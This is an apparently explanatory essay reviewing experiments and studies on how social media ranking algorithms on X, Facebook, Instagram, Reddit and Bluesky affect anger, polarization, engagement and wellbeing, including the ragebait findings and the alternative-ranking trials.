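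Epstein and colleagues used a model to label the values in posts. They didn't measure anger, although 404 Media and other outlets described the posts in this study as ragebait. A calm post in favour of school uniforms can conflict with someone's values without making anybody angry. The evidence that Twitter's algorithm amplified anger comes from Milli and colleagues. It is plausible that the mismatch in values consists of infuriating posts, but concluding this means combining two studies that measured different things at different times.

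Readers and software make different mistakes when they label anger. Readers understand jokes, pictures and references to the news, but their own politics can affect how angry they think an author is. GPT-4 has biases too, and in the study by Milli and colleagues it didn't have the images or linked pages, so it might label a sarcastic caption under a photo as friendly when a reader would find it vicious. Because the mistakes differ, the two methods' agreement on the overall pattern is reassuring.

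Epstein and colleagues trained their language model on labels written by people and designed it to allow for disagreement among the labelers. This makes sense when a label depends on the reader, because a single "correct" label would hide the disagreement. For example, one person may see a post about border controls as expressing concern for security, while another may see it as expressing dominance.

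Researchers also differ on which posts to count. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) uses a category of "intergroup, moralized, and emotional" content, which covers more than rage. A joyful post praising one's own side for bravely standing up for justice would seem to qualify, even if it contained no hostility. A feed could therefore score high in this category and low for anger.

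Labels for anger and political hostility don't reliably separate anger at an injustice from bait. In one invented post, a tenant writes that the governing party blocked money for heating repairs, that twelve families spent January in the cold, and that the people responsible should be ashamed. In another, an account that earns money from views writes that everyone who votes for that party is stupid, and dares them to prove otherwise. Both authors sound angry and attack a political side. Both posts may anger readers and will probably get plenty of replies.

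A tenant's angry complaint about cold flats and an insult posted as bait differ in whether they tell readers something true and important, and in why people wrote them. Whether a post is bait depends partly on the writer's motive, which neither a reader nor a language model can see in the text. The tenant's complaint may be sincere, but the same words can become bait if somebody else copies them to get views. An algorithm that demoted every post with a high anger score would hide the tenant's complaint along with the insult.

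Asking people whether they want to see such posts comes closer to capturing the difference, since many would want to know about the flats even though it upsets them, though a landlord might not. A platform can learn from stated preferences which anger a reader is willing to put up with, but not which anger is justified.

Replies are just as ambiguous. In the essay *Don't Feed It*, the writer finds it easy to ignore an opinion about a film but much harder to ignore somebody arguing about whether people like the writer should be allowed to use public restrooms. Replying feels like doing something, while muting and blocking are invisible. A person who cares about tolerance and replies to an intolerant post is acting on that value, but in the correlations above, the reply would count as a mismatch. The platform mistakenly treats the reply as a request for more such posts.

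### X's answer

X didn't respond to 404 Media's questions, but Nikita Bier did in a post on 18 August 2026. Bier had stepped down as head of product on 5 August and stayed on as an adviser, according to Engadget's *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining* (2026). The post was therefore the view of a well-informed former executive rather than a formal company statement.

Bier wrote that the finding was "no longer true", which doesn't contradict the study, since its data came from 2024. But Bier agreed with the researchers about the cause. "The largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor," Bier wrote, adding that X had known that angry replies led people to see more of the same. Bier's account may be better evidence for the feedback loop than the 65 or so replies in the study, because X has data from the whole platform.

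Bier said X fixed the problem in July by giving the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that this cut ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level. This was the change in favour of mutuals, people who follow each other. Bier's announcement at the time, reported by Social Media Today, described it as a "small tweak" and didn't mention ragebait. Bier didn't say how X had identified ragebait, over what period it had counted it, or whether there was a comparison group.

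The published code confirms the change, but it appears smaller than Bier described. By JOPR's reading, the reply weight for mutuals' original posts rose from 5 to 20, which is a fourfold increase rather than the fifteenfold one Bier described. The weight for strangers' posts stays the same, so a furious reply to a stranger still trains the model to show more posts like that one. The change can reduce ragebait only by moving mutuals' posts ahead of it. It does nothing for a user without mutuals, and it also boosts infuriating posts from mutuals.

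A tenfold reduction would therefore require a lot of friends' posts. In the one feed described in *Twitter Thoughts For You*, the share of posts from followed accounts rose by only ten percentage points. Even if every added post had replaced a piece of ragebait from a stranger, strangers' ragebait could have fallen by 90% only if it had started at about 11% of the feed or less. It may have started that low. But a feed that was half ragebait in June could not have become nearly free of it through a ten-point shift, though other users' feeds may have changed more.

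Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes, as several readers pointed out in comments on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* expresses doubt that releasing part of the code can settle arguments about bias, partly because it is unclear what role X's AI model Grok plays in choosing posts. The weight on replies is public, but the model has learned from data what makes a particular person likely to reply.

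X's vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, said that people can run the ranker themselves. Researchers with real users' histories could rank the same posts with and without the bonus for mutuals and count the hostile ones near the top of each ranking. They could also repeat the survey by Milli and colleagues to find out whether people want the posts that replaced the ragebait.

Without such a test, the public evidence for a large reduction is Bier's own statement. The evidence against it is no stronger. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* says that its reporter's own feed suggested otherwise, but one person's feed can't show what happened to everyone else's.

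## Switching off the algorithm, or the whole app

People use ranked feeds more than chronological ones, and companies usually take that as a sign that ranking improves the feed. The ratings showing that Twitter's ranking made the feed angrier covered only individual posts. To find out whether people are better or worse off, some researchers have changed people's feeds for weeks, and others have paid people to stop using an app.

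### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

During the 2020 US election campaign, researchers from universities and Meta moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranked feed to a chronological one. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the apps and were less active there. A company that judged its feed by engagement would have rejected the chronological version.

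Guess and colleagues also found that people with the chronological feed saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both apps. On Facebook, however, they saw fewer posts that were uncivil or contained slurs. Which feed someone would prefer therefore depends on whether they care more about civility or reliable sources.

The switch had no detectable effect on people's political attitudes or on polarization. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that researchers had provisionally concluded from such studies that algorithms had no measurable direct effect on politics. But the switch only removed ranking for people who already had it, and switching an algorithm off may not reverse any effects from years of use.

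### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both switching the algorithm off and switching it on. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users of X through the polling company YouGov. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked For You feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological Following feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the surveys at the start and end of the study. X was not involved.

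This amounts to two experiments. To measure the effect of switching the algorithm on, the researchers took people who started on the chronological feed and compared those assigned to the ranked feed with those who stayed on the chronological one. They made the same comparison among people who started on the ranked feed to measure the effect of switching the algorithm off.

| Outcome, in SD | Switching on | Switching off |
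|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Of these effects, only the increases in engagement and conservative views after people switched the algorithm on were statistically significant. Engagement was self-reported. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 82% said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

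Switching the algorithm on made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The changes seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. People did not become noticeably more attached to a party or more hostile to the other one, so a study that measured only affective polarization would have missed these changes in opinion.

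The wellbeing result is limited evidence about the feed's effect. The reported p-value implies a 95% range for the effect of switching the algorithm on, from a gain of about 0.04 SD to a loss of about 0.10. That rules out a large gain in wellbeing, but not a loss larger than any effect found in the largest experiment on quitting Facebook. The result is also based on satisfaction with life, which depends much more on health, work and family than on an app. Someone can get a better newspaper, enjoy it every morning and still report the same satisfaction with life. So the extra engagement is poor evidence that people were better off, though they may still have enjoyed the feed more.

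### Why switching off didn't undo switching on

The two X feeds contain quite different posts. The average post had 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological one. News organisations supplied 11% of the ranked posts and 27% of the chronological ones, while political activists supplied 27% and 21% respectively. Conservative posts were also somewhat more common in the ranked feed.

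People who saw more activists started to follow some of them. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on made people more likely to follow conservative activists, but had no significant effect on whether they followed liberal accounts. Using the algorithm also changed what people would see without it. If they went back to the chronological feed after seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be nine percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

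Suppose a woman follows 40 accounts, none of them activists. She switches the algorithm on, and activists write 25% of the posts she sees. She follows ten of these activists. When she switches the algorithm off, she gets posts from 50 accounts, and if they all post equally often, activists write 20% of her feed. Switching the algorithm on raised the activists' share by 25 percentage points, but switching it off lowered their share by only five. A researcher who ran only the second test would conclude that the algorithm adds very little activist content.

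A feed's measured effect therefore depends on where the user starts. When long-standing users of a ranked feed switch it off, they still follow accounts that ranking helped them find, so the test measures only what ranking adds to that list. This may be why the 2020 study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán told Science Media Centre Spain that neither kind of user in the X experiment was new to the platform, so the experiment doesn't show how the algorithm affects someone who has just joined.

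Another possible explanation is that the two groups were different kinds of people. Users have to choose the chronological feed deliberately, and those who had done so were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for serious news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to resemble each other, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. The evidence about later feeds also comes from a much smaller group, the 599 people who ran a browser extension at the end.

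The asymmetry is much clearer for politics than for engagement. Switching the algorithm off didn't move political views in the liberal direction at all, though it should have moved them 0.12 SD that way if it were the exact reverse of switching it on. For engagement, the margins of error around 0.14 and 0.06 overlap, so the true effects could be the same size.

### The feed people say they want

A 2026 poll reported in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%. The heaviest users of social media prefer the algorithm, by 44% to 38%. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) takes this to suggest that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it.

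That may be right, but people who already like the algorithm would also use their apps more. Age, too, could explain much of the difference between heavy and light users. In a January 2025 poll of 1,156 adults, YouGov found that people under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older people preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. The younger group was over three times as likely to spend five hours or more a day on social media. On X, however, the participants who had chosen the chronological feed used the platform slightly more often than the others, the reverse of the pattern in the poll.

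Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. When YouGov asked Americans about each option separately in 2023, 76% called chronological feeds a good idea and 48% said the same of algorithmic ones. Those figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% approved of both. If a poll makes these people choose, a mild preference for one feed may look like a rejection of the other.

About a quarter of Americans say they prefer an algorithmic feed, but three-quarters of participants were using one on X. X users differ from the general public, but For You is also the default, and people may leave it on without liking it. The people whom Gauthier and colleagues moved off it don't seem to have minded much. The share who said they used X at least as much as before was 1.6 percentage points lower than among those who kept the ranked feed, a difference that could be due to chance.

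Hutchinson (2026), in *Australia moves to enable algorithm opt-outs*, reported in September that new Australian rules would require platforms to let users set a chronological feed as their default. Australia's parliament passed online safety laws with an algorithm feature in November, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026), and the group that campaigned for them now wants Britain to make recommendation algorithms opt-in. If most people keep the default, opt-in and opt-out rules could leave very different numbers of people on each feed, even if people's preferences stay the same.

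### Paying people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested a bigger change by asking people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They reported higher wellbeing and held less polarized views, but they also knew less about the news. Whether the month off looks like a success therefore depends on whether researchers measure mood or knowledge of current affairs.

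People who took a break from Facebook for the experiment kept using it less afterward and valued it less. The payment they wanted for staying off fell by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*. In an early draft, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) stressed that any tendency to overvalue Facebook was probably small compared with the large benefit people got from it. In the published abstract, they stressed instead that the usual measures may overstate that benefit. Both readings fit the data. Someone who wanted $50 before the break would want $43 after it, which is still a lot for a free app.

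*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app being studied. A randomly chosen 27% got an offer of $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The others got $25 to stay off for one week, so that everybody would feel part of the same study. The results therefore show the effect of five extra weeks away.

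Before and after, participants said how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, on a scale from "never" (0) to "all of the time" (4). The researchers reversed the scores for depression and anxiety, put all three answers on a common scale and averaged them into an index. Leaving Facebook improved this index by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041.

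These effects are small. Averaged over both apps and all three questions, the change is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook effect is about 22% of the average improvement from psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, and the Instagram effect is about 15%. In seven earlier experiments on leaving social media, including the one from 2018, the weighted average effect was larger, at 0.11 SD, but most of those studies were far smaller and their results much less precise.

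Reason (2025) objects that the Instagram effect isn't statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, as the researchers themselves reported. They had 61 main outcomes, mostly political, so about three would look significant by chance even if leaving the apps did nothing. The Instagram result would pass the usual threshold if it were the only one tested. The Facebook result is still clearly significant after the correction.

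The effects may also be larger for some people than the average suggests. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for every other group of Instagram users were less than half that. On Facebook, people over 35 gained most. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so the results are better treated as leads for another study than as findings.

The results also depend on what people did with the time they freed. Leaving Facebook freed 37 minutes a day on the phone, but total phone use fell by only nine minutes because people opened other apps instead. Among those who left Instagram, total phone use didn't fall detectably. The Instagram experiment is therefore closer to a comparison of Instagram with TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and a web browser than to a test of life without social media. If those replacements are about as good or bad for people's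 moods as Instagram is, the measured effect will be small even if Instagram's own influence is strong.

### Short experiments and reported moods

Seven weeks is long for an experiment of this kind, but people use these apps for years. Pandora's listeners took about a year to respond fully to extra ads, and the effects of a feed could take as long to build up, or they could fade. Someone who leaves Facebook may enjoy the first month and then begin to miss invitations, or may find other ways to hear about them. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether the effects grow or fade over time.

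Self-reported moods have a different weakness, because participants know what the experiment is about. A person paid to give up Facebook may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. Having the comparison group leave for a week reduces this problem, but Allcott and colleagues say they can't rule it out. People who took the longer break also received $125 more, which might by itself have cheered some of them up.

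Facebook showed invitations to 10.6 million users, and fewer than 1% completed the study. The study accepted only people willing to leave the app for $25 a week, which excluded those who value it most. The researchers weighted the results to match ordinary users on politics, education and use of the app, but weighting can't show how people who refused would have felt if they had left.

The scales differ as well. A stressful feed should show up more readily in answers about anxiety over the past four weeks than in answers about satisfaction with life. The 0.060 SD effect of leaving Facebook and the 0.03 SD effect of switching on X's algorithm come from different questions, put to users of different platforms in different years, so they don't show that an app matters twice as much as its ranking.

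### Using an app and wishing it didn't exist

The people in these experiments wanted to be paid to quit apps that, on average, seemed to make them feel slightly worse. One explanation is habit. Another is that each person was deciding whether to quit while everyone else stayed.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested this second explanation on American college students. The standard way to value an app is to ask how much people would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. By that measure, TikTok and Instagram benefited the students. When the researchers also counted how an app's users affect people who don't use it, the estimated benefit became negative.

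A later account, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), describes a three-step study of more than 1,000 students. On average, users wanted $55 to give up TikTok on their own for four weeks and $47 to give up Instagram. As in the survey about Facebook's ads, the offers could turn out to be real.

Next, the researchers told students that all other participants at their university would be asked to deactivate as well. The prices fell to $39 and $37, since an app is less useful when fewer friends are on it, which economists call a network effect. This effect alone can't make anyone want an app to disappear, because the app is still useful to them when more people use it.

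Finally, students said how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants at their university, themselves included, leave together. Current users were now willing to pay an average of $24 for everyone to leave TikTok and $6 for everyone to leave Instagram.

Two comparisons explain how the same people could give both answers:

price to quit alone = value of using the app − value of being the only one without it

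value of the app's existence = value of using the app − value of nobody having it

If nobody having the app counts as zero, the students' answers imply the following averages for current users.

| Four weeks in which... | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on campus has the app | $0 | $0 |
| The student and everyone else use it | −$24 | −$6 |
| The student quits and everyone else stays | −$79 | −$53 |

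Once the others are on TikTok, the student is $55 better off using it than quitting alone, and so opens it every day. A company that logged this behaviour would see a loyal user. But the student would still prefer the outcome in the first row, which is only possible if everybody else quits too. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

The researchers also asked users who wanted an app switched off why they kept using it. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of these Instagram users but only 40% of these TikTok users, where habit or entertainment may explain more of the use. As a check, the researchers asked the students about Maps, which has no social side. Only 5% said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram.

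The two ways of asking can give different results. Judged by payments, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off if the app vanished from campus. Asked directly whether they'd prefer a world without the app, only 33% of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57% of Instagram users. TikTok looks like the bigger trap on the first measure and Instagram on the second. But the first question is about a month on one campus and the second is about the whole world for good, so a student might welcome a month without TikTok before exams and still be glad that it exists.

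People may also pay to shut an app down for reasons other than their own loss. Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83% would have paid something for the shutdown. Some probably felt left out, but others may have disapproved of the app or thought their friends would be happier without it. College students also live unusually close to the people who might leave them out, so the trap may be weaker for a 50-year-old who uses Facebook to follow a gardening group.

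The deactivation experiments also seem to conflict with the trap. If quitting alone is the worst position, people who left Facebook while their friends stayed should have felt worse, but on average they felt slightly better. The samples were different, and people who would suffer most from leaving could refuse the offer. People may also overestimate how much they will miss an app. The students' prices were based on what they expected to feel, whereas the mood surveys measured how people felt afterwards. The 14% fall in the value people placed on Facebook after a month away is consistent with this explanation.

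The amount people would have to be paid to quit an app while everyone else stays is therefore an awkward measure of the feed's quality, because it includes compensation for being left out. The study of Facebook's ads also relied on this measure. If a football club moves its match announcements to Facebook, members will want more money to leave, even though the feed hasn't improved.

Paying people one at a time to leave an app can't show what would happen if everyone left, or if the app had never arrived. The closest test of this is Facebook's early history, when it opened to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005. Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin that used the staggered openings to estimate that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD. That is about 40% more than the benefit of leaving Facebook on one's own in 2020. Facebook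 had no news feed in 2004 and 2005, so a ranking algorithm can't have been the cause.

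## Alternative rankings tested on Facebook, Reddit, X and Bluesky

Turning off a ranking algorithm tests only one alternative, a list of the newest posts. A platform could also rank posts by something other than engagement. Around the 2024 US presidential election, three teams of researchers built such rankings and randomly assigned people to them for between a week and six months. In one experiment, people rated their experience slightly worse with the new rankings than with the platforms' own, but in another they enjoyed the redesigned feed more than an engagement-based one.

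### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative rankings with the default ones on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers chose three of the five through a competition and added two themselves. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people, 2,729 of whom kept the default rankings as a control group.

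Participants installed a Chrome extension. When someone opened one of the three sites, the extension sent the first posts, usually about 50, to the researchers' server, which could reorder them, remove some or add others. The server took half a second to respond for everyone, including the control group, so a slower feed can't explain any difference between the groups.

| Ranking | What it did to the feed |
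|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved insults, threats and moral outrage down |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that clash with stereotypes of the parties, such as news that Texas produces more solar power than California |
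| Diverse Approval | Replaced all political posts with political posts likely to interest both parties |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed |

Diverse Approval is an example of bridging-based ranking, which rewards posts that people on opposing sides both value. X uses a similar rule for Community Notes, the explanatory notes that users attach to misleading posts. For Diverse Approval, a language model estimated how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post, on a scale from 1 to 5. The score was the lower of the two:

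bridging score = min(Democrats' rating, Republicans' rating)

A post needed at least 3 to qualify. The table shows three invented posts.

| Post | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke about a Republican senator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A report on the price of insulin | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A veteran's story about a delayed hospital appointment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

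A ranking designed to please a Democratic reader would put the joke first. A ranking by average would put it level with the insulin report, and Diverse Approval would exclude it. But the researchers didn't systematically check the model's estimates against the opinions of real Democrats and Republicans, so some posts estimated to appeal to both parties may not have done so.

The two rankings with "bridging" in their names scored a post's tone rather than its appeal to each side. A teacher's account of why she supports a strike could score highly for compassion and personal experience and still annoy half its readers. These rankings moved posts an average of about 15 places in a list of 50, but never added or removed any.

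### What changed and which rankings changed it

The table gives the effect of each ranking compared with the control group. Bold figures are statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Ranking | Affective polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Wellbeing (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) | X (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
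| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | +0.003 | **−0.37** | **−0.22** | **+0.48** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | +0.013 | **−0.46** | −0.14 | **+0.36** |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | +0.06 | +0.01 | **−0.51** |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | −0.016 | **−0.38** | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| Pooled result | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | −0.003 | **−0.37** | **−0.20** | **+0.32** |

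The new rankings reduced polarization slightly. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants felt about 40 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other, and the new rankings narrowed this gap by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth. The 1.5-point change narrowly misses statistical significance on its own, but the change in the full index, which also covers how comfortable people are having friends from each party, is statistically significant.

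About half of the fall seems to have come from people feeling cooler towards their own party, and the rest from feeling warmer towards the other. The index counts both changes equally, but someone who hoped the feed would make people more generous to their opponents would value only the second. Neither change is statistically significant by itself.

The fall in reported experience is also small, but the evidence for it is stronger. The researchers planned ten main outcomes. Judging by the published margins of error, the result for experience would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests, but the result for polarization would not. The better evidence that polarization fell is that all five estimates show a decrease, as you'd expect if several kinds of change have a small effect.

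Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the fall in reported experience. Add News did worst on that measure, but it also produced the largest estimated drop in polarization. It didn't make people noticeably better at telling true headlines from false ones, although that was its original purpose.

None of the rankings had a detectable effect on wellbeing. The 95% range for the pooled estimate runs from a loss of about 0.04 SD to a gain of about 0.03 SD. A new ranking therefore probably did less for wellbeing than leaving Facebook altogether, which improved mood by 0.06 SD, though the two studies used different questions.

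### Time moved in opposite directions

In the pooled results, participants spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook (about 7% less), 12 fewer on Reddit (about 11% less) and 19 more on X (about 11% more). The changes are proportionally larger than the seconds suggest, because participants used the sites only briefly in the browser.

The pooled figures for time may not cover all five rankings. They match the researchers' separate estimates for the two rankings that only reordered posts almost to the third decimal place. A simple average of all five would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. These changes are in the same directions as the pooled figures, but the increase on X is less than half as large.

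The ranking that moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down increased time spent on X but reduced it on Facebook and Reddit. If time spent measured quality, the ranking would have improved X and made the other two sites worse. That could happen, since the same rule acts on different posts and communities, but users reported no measurable change in their experience across the three sites. A company testing the ranking on Facebook would probably have rejected it because engagement fell, while a company testing it on X might have launched it.

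The increase in time spent on X is evidence against the common assumption that a company's ranking already keeps users on the site for as long as possible, so that any other ranking must reduce the time they spend there. In their summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge researchers say they don't know why time rose on X and fell on the other two sites.

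Some of the time may have moved from one site to another, since the extension changed all three at once. Among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before the change, time on Facebook didn't measurably fall, as you'd expect if people who used both sites had swapped a few minutes of Facebook for X. But time on Reddit fell even among people who hadn't used X, so switching to X can't be the whole explanation. The extension also couldn't record time on phones, so someone who closed Facebook on a laptop and opened it on a phone would appear to have used it less.

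Diverse Approval had the opposite effect on X, cutting time there by half a minute a day, or about 17%. It replaced every political post in the feed, and many people may go to X for those posts. Challenging Stereotypes replaced only the most political fifth, and time on X rose. Nobody has tested whether the amount replaced caused the difference.

Challenging Stereotypes also found that engagement on X rose while people's ratings of their experience fell. Likes, shares and other actions on X went from about 2.0 a day to 2.7. The ratings cover all three sites, so people may have enjoyed X more and the others less. Or surprising political posts may have given people more to respond to but less to enjoy.

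The measures also gave different results by party. Across all the rankings, reported experience fell by 0.05 SD among Democrats and hardly at all among Republicans. Time on the three sites combined fell by about 0.7 minutes a day among Republicans and hardly at all among Democrats, though this difference between the parties could be due to chance.

### Hostile posts on X

The five rankings changed so many things that it is hard to tell which changes mattered. A shorter experiment on X changed only how many hostile political posts people saw. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues also used a browser extension to rerank American users' feeds in the summer of 2024. They described the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic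 social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of these counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of participants' feeds before the experiment.

The researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. In one, which 727 people completed, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, which 529 people completed, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics. The extension altered the feeds for a week, after three days of ordinary use.

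| Outcome compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the week (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The close match between the two experiments makes the effect more convincing. But it is odd that a 23% increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91% cut. The margins of error are wide, and the 2.1-point gain in warmth could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1. The added posts all came from the reader's own side, so they may also have had a stronger effect than the ones the extension pushed down.

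Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-point result with this one, but the 2.1 points measure only warmth towards the other party. Their 1.5 points measure the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, which can also narrow when people cool towards their own side.

The answers about emotions depended on when the researchers asked. When people answered questions in the feed, their responses showed clear changes in anger and sadness. When the same people answered a survey at the end about their emotions over the week, their responses showed no significant difference. People may forget brief anger by the end of a week. One could reasonably argue that such anger doesn't matter, or that it matters a great deal if it happens every day.

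About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect of the extension. This makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also means people can respond to a change in ranking without being able to say what changed, so asking users whether an algorithm has improved may miss real effects.

### Less hostility and less time

The first version of the paper by Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X. ScienceBlog and The Decoder report that in the published version, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time there and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. Suppose a woman used to see 100 posts a day and like five on average, and now sees 80 and likes 4.4. Her feed is now worse if measured by her total likes, which fell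 by 12%, but better if measured by the share of posts she likes, which rose from 5% to 5.5%.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, also found that a less hostile feed can cost a company money. They hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads.

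These results seem to conflict with the extra time on X in the six-month experiment. But hiding toxic posts, or pushing them far down the feed, leaves less to read near the top, whereas the six-month experiment's most successful ranking on X moved hostile posts down only within the same batch of 50 and also moved constructive ones up. Participants in the experiment on hostile posts had also agreed to use X every day in a browser, and they averaged 44 minutes a day, compared with about three in the six-month experiment. The evidence therefore doesn't show that reducing hostility generally lowers engagement, or that companies can do it without losing any.

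### A redesigned feed on Bluesky

Browser extensions can only rearrange or add to what a platform sends. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build whole feeds that its users can choose. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an experiment with such feeds, led by the social psychologist William Brady. It enrolled 2,000 people and ran for eight weeks around the election.

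The researchers randomly gave each person one of three feeds. The first was chronological, and the second ranked posts by predicted engagement, choosing popular posts similar to ones the person had already responded to. The third began the same way, but moved political and social posts down if they were toxic and up if they were constructive. It also moved down posts by anyone who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, about 1% of users. The aim was to stop a small number of extreme and very active accounts from dominating the feed.

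In a pilot, the researchers used this formula:

score = ln(likes) × (0.965 × T + 1.02 × C) / (T + C)

Here T is the probability that readers would call the post toxic, and C is the probability that they would call it constructive. The natural logarithm, ln, keeps the most popular posts from dominating the ranking. A purely toxic post with 1,000 likes scores 6.91 × 0.965 = 6.67, and a purely constructive post needs about 690 likes to match it. Although this preference is mild, it reduced toxic posts in the pilot's simulated feeds from 4.3% of the top 250 to 2.8%, close to the 2.9% share among Bluesky posts in general.

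In the real experiment, posts about political groups, morality and emotion made up a far larger share of the engagement-based feed than of what people were writing. The redesigned feed also overrepresented these posts, but by less. The chronological feed came closest to the mix people were writing. If the only aim were to avoid amplifying divisive posts, the chronological feed would have been the best of the three.

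Although its formula rewarded constructive posts, the redesigned feed contained slightly fewer of them than the engagement-based one. One cause was the rule against frequent posters, who write more toxic posts than other people but also more reasoned political arguments. Another was that about 10% of the posts the software labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement-based ranking promoted.

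Measuring divisive content was also difficult. The researchers' first software for detecting posts about social groups agreed with human readers only 62% of the time. They replaced it with a language model that agreed 80% of the time and then relabelled every post. The new labels suggested that the original software had underestimated how much the engagement-based feed amplified such posts.

Northwestern University (2026), where Brady works, reports that the redesign reduced divisive content without hurting people's overall experience. Northwestern IPR, the university's policy research institute, makes the stronger claim that the redesign made social media more enjoyable. Both can be true, because the surveys had separate questions about Bluesky as a whole and about the posts people saw. Someone may find the posts more interesting without liking the platform more.

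*Nature* reviewed the plan for this study before the researchers collected the data, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. But the plan lists enjoyment as an exploratory outcome rather than a main one, so this finding deserves a little more caution.

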